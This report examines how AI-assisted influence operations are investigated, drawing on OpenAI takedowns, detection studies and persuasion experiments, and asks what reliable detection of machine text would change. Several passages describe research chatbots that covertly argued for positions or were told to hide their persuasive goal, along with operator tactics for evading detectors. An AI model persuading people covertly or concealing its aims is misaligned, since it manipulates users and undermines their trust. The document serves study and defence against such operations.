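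The same report describes longer articles with mixed authorship. A user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write commentary on African politics, and entered edits and detailed feedback in Russian that the user said came from a manager. The user also told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had removed the dashes, leaving the text garbled.

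This investigation started with a tip from Meta, and some of the best evidence required no access to ChatGPT. Many of the articles carried the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen in Norway. Investigators found no record of him in the national research database or the university's library. A photograph published as Godsin's also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Any newspaper that received one of these articles could have made the same checks, whether or not it suspected a chatbot.

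Another network defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its users generated articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Part of the network was exposed by public information on Facebook, where the pages' transparency settings listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

The records can also reveal operations that mostly use other companies' models. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that was clearly the same one. The report named a hashtag, which investigators used to find matching posts on X and other sites. OpenAI's models apparently wrote none of them.

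The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI matched some of these claims to public posts but could not confirm them all. Staff also have a reason to exaggerate their success when they report to a superior.

Another operation also used ChatGPT for paperwork. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation that used a supposed think tank and an Iranian one that planted articles under the names of invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian users mainly wrote internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. Even a perfect detector of ChatGPT's prose might therefore have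 found little in what the Russian operation published.

### Signals across many accounts

Outsiders rarely have an AI provider's records, but they can compare accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) shows how such comparisons can extend an investigation. OpenAI had banned two groups of users, probably in China, who generated short comments in bulk. One group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, while the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

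OpenAI then linked the second group to a set of X accounts that had posted no text from OpenAI's models. These accounts reposted and amplified the group's posts. On one occasion, accounts from both the group and this set quoted the same tweet by a stranger within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted very little.

OpenAI had a stake in the investigation, because the accounts were falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. But the behaviour it describes was public, and X appears to have suspended the accounts independently. The link is therefore reasonably convincing, although it doesn't show whether a machine wrote the posts.

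Academic researchers have looked for signals that could work without starting from a known account. They look across many texts, which together contain more evidence than one. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) suggests looking for accounts whose views and manner are unusually steady. Four small language models played eight political characters, such as a sarcastic far-right one, and replied to posts from 180 online debates. One of the four, Qwen3, also scored how strongly each reply, including its own, expressed the character's ideology. For a typical character, the standard deviation of the scores was only about 6% of their average.

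Nobody knows whether that is unusually steady, because Olejnik did not score any human accounts the same way. Party activists may hold their opinions just as firmly. One of the eight characters also varied by 23%, and the replies were short and all in English. The idea needs testing on real accounts, including those of committed partisans, before anyone uses it to accuse a person of being a machine.

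Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, combined four signals from over 350,000 messages on the messaging service Telegram and the discussion site Reddit. For each channel or community, they calculated:

score = (H + B + R − D) ÷ 4

H measures how similar the messages are in meaning, R how many common three-word phrases the source shares with other channels, and D how varied its vocabulary is. B measures whether posts arrive in bursts. It compares the average gap between posts, μ, with the standard deviation of the gaps, σ:

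B = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ)

A channel that posts exactly once an hour has a σ of 0, so B is −1. Long silences broken by flurries of posts push B towards 1. The researchers rescale all four measures to a 0–1 range before combining them, and higher scores are supposed to indicate coordination.

Rybar's channel ranked last among the Telegram channels on the coordination score for all six events studied, even though OpenAI had found ChatGPT's text on it. This is mainly because Rybar posts in Russian, so it shares almost no phrases with English-language channels, and Russian's many word endings make its vocabulary look more varied. The score doesn't measure machine authorship, so OpenAI's finding doesn't prove the ranking wrong. But an investigator who used the ranking to choose which channels to examine would have given Rybar the lowest priority.

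High scores are also hard to interpret. On the war in Ukraine, the pro-Russian channel Intel Slava scored highest at 0.450, but WarTranslated, which the researchers place on the Ukrainian and Western side, was close behind at 0.407. WarTranslated scored highest on American diplomacy over Ukraine. News channels all post in bursts when something happens, and they use the same names and phrases to report it. The researchers had no list of channels known to be coordinated, so they could not measure how often the score was right. Reddit data were available for only two of the six events.

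### Which evidence did the work?

Storm-1516's operators apparently ran their own models, so no provider had records of their prompts. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) reports that hackers published data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia who is considered the operation's architect. Journalists who examined the data found that a Russian think tank with government ties had financed Dougan's work, which analysis of the articles could not have established.

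The table sorts the evidence in eight of the cases by type. A dash means the published accounts report no important evidence of that type.

| Operation | Account or device records | Slips in the text | Behaviour and outside checks | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 and CopyCop | Dougan's hacked devices | Leaked instructions on 50 sites | Recycled sentences, copied news sites | Weak clue to the model |
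| International Burke Institute | ChatGPT accounts | "Svetofor coalition" | Copied articles, false bylines | – |
| Rybar's tweets | Six tweets matched to one prompt | – | – | – |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | ChatGPT account | Garbled text where dashes had been | Meta's tip, untraceable author | – |
| Rudnev campaign | ChatGPT accounts | – | Locations of page managers | – |
| Campaign against Takaichi | User's status reports | – | Matching hashtags | – |
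| Data centre comments | ChatGPT accounts, work reports | – | – | – |
| False claims about ChatGPT data | – | – | Reposts and quotes shared with known accounts | – |

Records contributed to seven of the eight cases, behaviour and outside checks to six, and slips to three. Style contributed to one, and only after other investigators had exposed the websites.

These counts exaggerate the importance of account records, because seven of the cases come from OpenAI, which reports what it finds in its own records. The counts also include only detected operations. If an operator ran an open-weight model privately, deleted the model's comments before publishing and avoided linking the accounts, investigators would have little evidence except writing style, and the operation might never appear in such a table.

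## What would reliable detection change for influence operations?

When an operator leaves no other traces, investigators have only writing style to go on. Suppose a detector could use style to flag every machine-written comment and article, however short, without ever flagging a person's own writing. No such detector exists, but imagining one helps to separate the problems that better software could solve from those it couldn't.

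### Would readers be less persuaded?

If detection stopped operators from using machine-written articles, they could go back to human-written ones, which persuade about as well. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared the two in a survey of 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three new articles on each topic. Among respondents who read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Agreement was 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 version and 47.4% among those who read the original.

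The gap closed with a little human help: agreement reached 46.4% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a clear statement of the claim and better-written examples to copy. With this help, the best of the three articles on each topic reached 52.7%, but the researchers apparently chose those articles using respondents' own answers, so luck probably explains part of that figure.

In three experiments with 4,829 Americans, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that machine-written messages moved support for policies by about two to four points on a scale from 0 to 100 (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*). For a public smoking ban, machine-written messages moved support by 3.6 points and messages by ordinary people moved it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the shifts were 1.8 and 2.4 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

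In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, or roughly ten points against seven.

People find it hard to match a model in one-to-one conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points, and AI did 8.2 points better. AI also beat elite competitive debaters. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. But those debaters shifted views by 9.7 points, so even the restricted model was probably about twice as persuasive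 as an ordinary person. An operator who had to replace chatbots with hired staff would therefore lose little persuasive power in articles but a good deal in one-to-one arguments.

All these experiments used paid participants, which probably exaggerates the effects. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. For some users, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

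The covert arguments never reached 40% of the users who were supposed to receive them. If only the other 60% changed their views, the average effect on them was still just 0.06, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The comparison somewhat favours the conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. Still, this is the best evidence here about everyday use, and it suggests that much covert persuasion fails because the subject seldom comes up, so detection would make no difference in those cases.

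### Do labels weaken the message?

A platform with a perfect detector could label every machine-written post. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

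The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total effect. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they hadn't ignored it. But the label flatteringly described the AI as an "expert", and few Americans had firm views on these policies, so a blunter label or a more divisive subject might have produced a different result.

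Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label and a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Telling readers that ChatGPT had generated a news article about universal basic income lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The label also slightly reduced readers' interest in the policy but had no significant effect on their support for it.

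The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. This is compatible with the finding by Gallegos and colleagues, because people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which an "AI-generated" label made people less likely to believe the claims in posts with misleading images, but hardly less willing to share the posts. One likely reason labels work differently on images than on written arguments is that a fake photograph serves as evidence that something happened, and the label removes that evidence. Learning who wrote an argument against a tax doesn't change how good the argument is.

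Disclosing a message's purpose reduces its persuasive effect more than disclosing that a machine wrote it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support shifted by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Almost everybody already knew they were talking to a machine, so the label alone added little information. Labels might have a larger effect on social media posts, where the author is less obvious.

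Similarly, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct a misconception they held about economic policy. The warning made the correction 28% less effective. Readers seem to resist a message when they learn of a motive behind it, and detecting that a machine wrote the message doesn't reveal the motive.

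### Machine text or hidden coordination?

A platform could go further than labels and remove whatever the detector flags, so that users don't see those posts and can't be persuaded by them. But many of the removed posts would be honest, because people also use chatbots to draft, polish and translate their own opinions.

Suppose a video has 10,000 comments, and 500 of them come from an influence operation that uses a chatbot. If a fifth of the other 9,500 also contain chatbot prose, a perfect detector will flag 2,400 comments, of which 1,900 (79%) will be from genuine commenters. All 2,400 will contain chatbot prose, but anyone who takes a flag as proof of deception will usually be wrong.

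The alternative is a rule against hidden coordination, which would forbid disguising one organisation's work as the independent views of many people. The table compares how the two rules would treat some political texts.

| Text | Rule against machine text | Rule against hidden coordination |
|---|---|---|
| A refugee's column, translated by a chatbot | Forbids it | Allows it |
| A resident's letter against a new road, drafted by a chatbot | Forbids it | Allows it |
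| A contractor's chatbot letters from twenty invented residents | Forbids them | Forbids them |
| The same twenty letters, written by hand | Allows them | Forbids them |
| Copied articles on a front organisation's site, under false bylines | Allows them | Forbids them |

The second rule targets the deception itself, but it is harder to enforce because a platform needs account records or other evidence from outside the text. The platform can make mistakes here too, such as treating party volunteers who post the same slogans on the same evening as an influence operation.

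Goldstein and colleagues expected work on detecting fake accounts and other infrastructure to become more important as AI made propaganda cheaper to produce. They noted that such methods work whether a person or a machine wrote the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) supports this approach, reporting that operators in the company's own investigations typically combined AI with websites and social media accounts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would keep the European Union's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and add a duty to disclose what the system is meant to achieve.

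Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, shows why machine origin is a poor indicator of propaganda. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) used a language model to classify 673,127 posts from the site and checked a sample against two experts' judgments. Only 1% of the posts were political propaganda. A perfect detector of machine-generated text would flag nearly every post, and moderators would still have to find that 1%. They would benefit more from knowing that 50 of the site's 93,714 agents produced about half of the propaganda.

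### How would operators respond?

Some operators would hire people, at a cost that would depend mainly on how much text they needed. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. At that speed, and at the £12 an hour the researchers paid ordinary participants, 10,000 comments would cost about £3,200 in wages and a million would cost about £320,000. These figures are rough because wages vary between countries and operators would also need supervisors. A government could easily afford the smaller sum and probably the larger one. A small contractor who planned to flood every local news site in a country might have to give up.

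Goldstein and colleagues point out that AI lets propagandists shift money from writing to building fake accounts and websites that look credible. A reliable detector would force them to move some of that money back to writing. It would also remove the help that chatbots give operators who write poorly in the target language. But the original propaganda in their experiment was highly persuasive even though it contained typing and grammar mistakes and only 52.4% of readers thought it well written. Clumsier prose might mainly help investigators, by giving them more slips like "Svetofor coalition" to work with.

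Copying articles is cheaper than hiring writers, and most of the articles the International Burke Institute copied would pass even a perfect detector because people wrote them. Operators could also have a chatbot supply the arguments and pay a writer to reword them, and the result would pass too.

If a platform only labelled machine text, an operator could keep using the chatbot and explain the label away. A fake account posing as a pensioner could say that AI had helped with the spelling, an explanation many real pensioners could also give. Results from Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label would do little to make the argument less persuasive.

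These responses would make a perfect detector less useful over time, but not worthless, because every operator who switched to hired writers would produce less text for the same money. Output would fall most for operations that depend on long conversations with many people, since people would have to write every reply.

### Who would pay for correct flags?

A flag would mean that a model had generated the words, but many readers would take it to mean that no real person was behind them. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that such labels made people distrust even true or human-made headlines, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. A constituent who had a chatbot tidy a letter to a politician could face the same reaction.

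Detection may reduce trust in the writer more than trust in the message. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (Rae, 2024), people who thought a creator had used AI felt more negatively about the creator but judged the content no differently. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes a study in which a label on an attack ad hurt the candidate who had made the attack and didn't change opinions of the target. This loss of trust would harm an influence operation much less than a candidate or a charity, because the operation can abandon an invented persona and create another.

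The timing of disclosure also affects trust. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Admitting AI use at the start made the message less credible but preserved trust in the institution, whereas revealing it later substantially damaged trust in the source. If someone else's detector exposed an organisation's undisclosed AI use, the organisation would face this loss of trust even if everything it had published was true.

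Partisans could also mislead people with correct flags. People already suspect their opponents' accounts of being bots more readily than their own side's. If each side ran the detector only on the other's posts, both would collect many correct flags and could conclude that the other side had no real supporters.

Governments could use flags in the same way against critics. If an exile used a chatbot to translate a column, a ministry could publish a correct detection result and dismiss the criticism as machine propaganda. Labelling laws could make this easier. According to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025 and penalises people who remove them. A critic who polished an essay with a chatbot and deleted the label could therefore be penalised whether or not the essay was accurate.

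Readers could also trust unflagged text more than they should. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users real and AI-generated images. Labels made AI images seem less authentic by 0.27 standard deviations and unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, by 0.057. The increase was clear only for genuine photographs, so this experiment alone doesn't show that labels make unlabelled fakes seem more authentic. But *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people who saw labels on AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images.

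The same thing could happen with text, although these experiments used images. Better detection might even strengthen the effect, because readers would have good reason to believe that unflagged text was written by a person. Some would then assume it was also honest, which would help paid trolls who write their own posts.

### Where would a detector help most?

Reliable detection would immediately improve measurement. Researchers could count the machine-written comments on a platform without having to estimate how many the detector had missed or wrongly flagged. They could also determine when a known propaganda site adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* compared articles from before and after a state-backed site adopted AI, and found evidence that the tools had increased the number of articles and the range of subjects. Similar comparisons across hundreds of sites would show whether AI usually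 expands an operation or mostly replaces its writers.

Flags would also help investigators decide where to look. In the example with 10,000 comments, the operation wrote 5% of all comments but 21% of the flagged ones. An investigator who began with flagged comments would find the operation's work about four times as often as one who picked comments at random. Information about the accounts would narrow the search further. An investigator could conclude little from one flagged comment by a supposed local nurse, but 200 a day from the same account would justify checking when the account was created and which other accounts share its posts. These checks could provide evidence of deception, which the flags alone could not.

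A detector that also identified the exact model could help link websites. Thousands of unrelated sites may use ChatGPT, so finding that two sites both use it would be almost no evidence of a link. If forty supposed local newspapers all used the same rare, privately modified model, that would be a good reason to compare their owners and hosting and look for repeated sentences. The rewriting test on the Storm-1516 articles was much too weak to connect sites in this way.

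The greatest benefit might come from finding automated accounts that pose as people and argue with voters one to one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for such conversations, and a model has its clearest advantage over hired staff there. If a platform detected the automation, it could suspend the account until somebody disclosed who was running it and why. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved its effect. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since an operator could lie.
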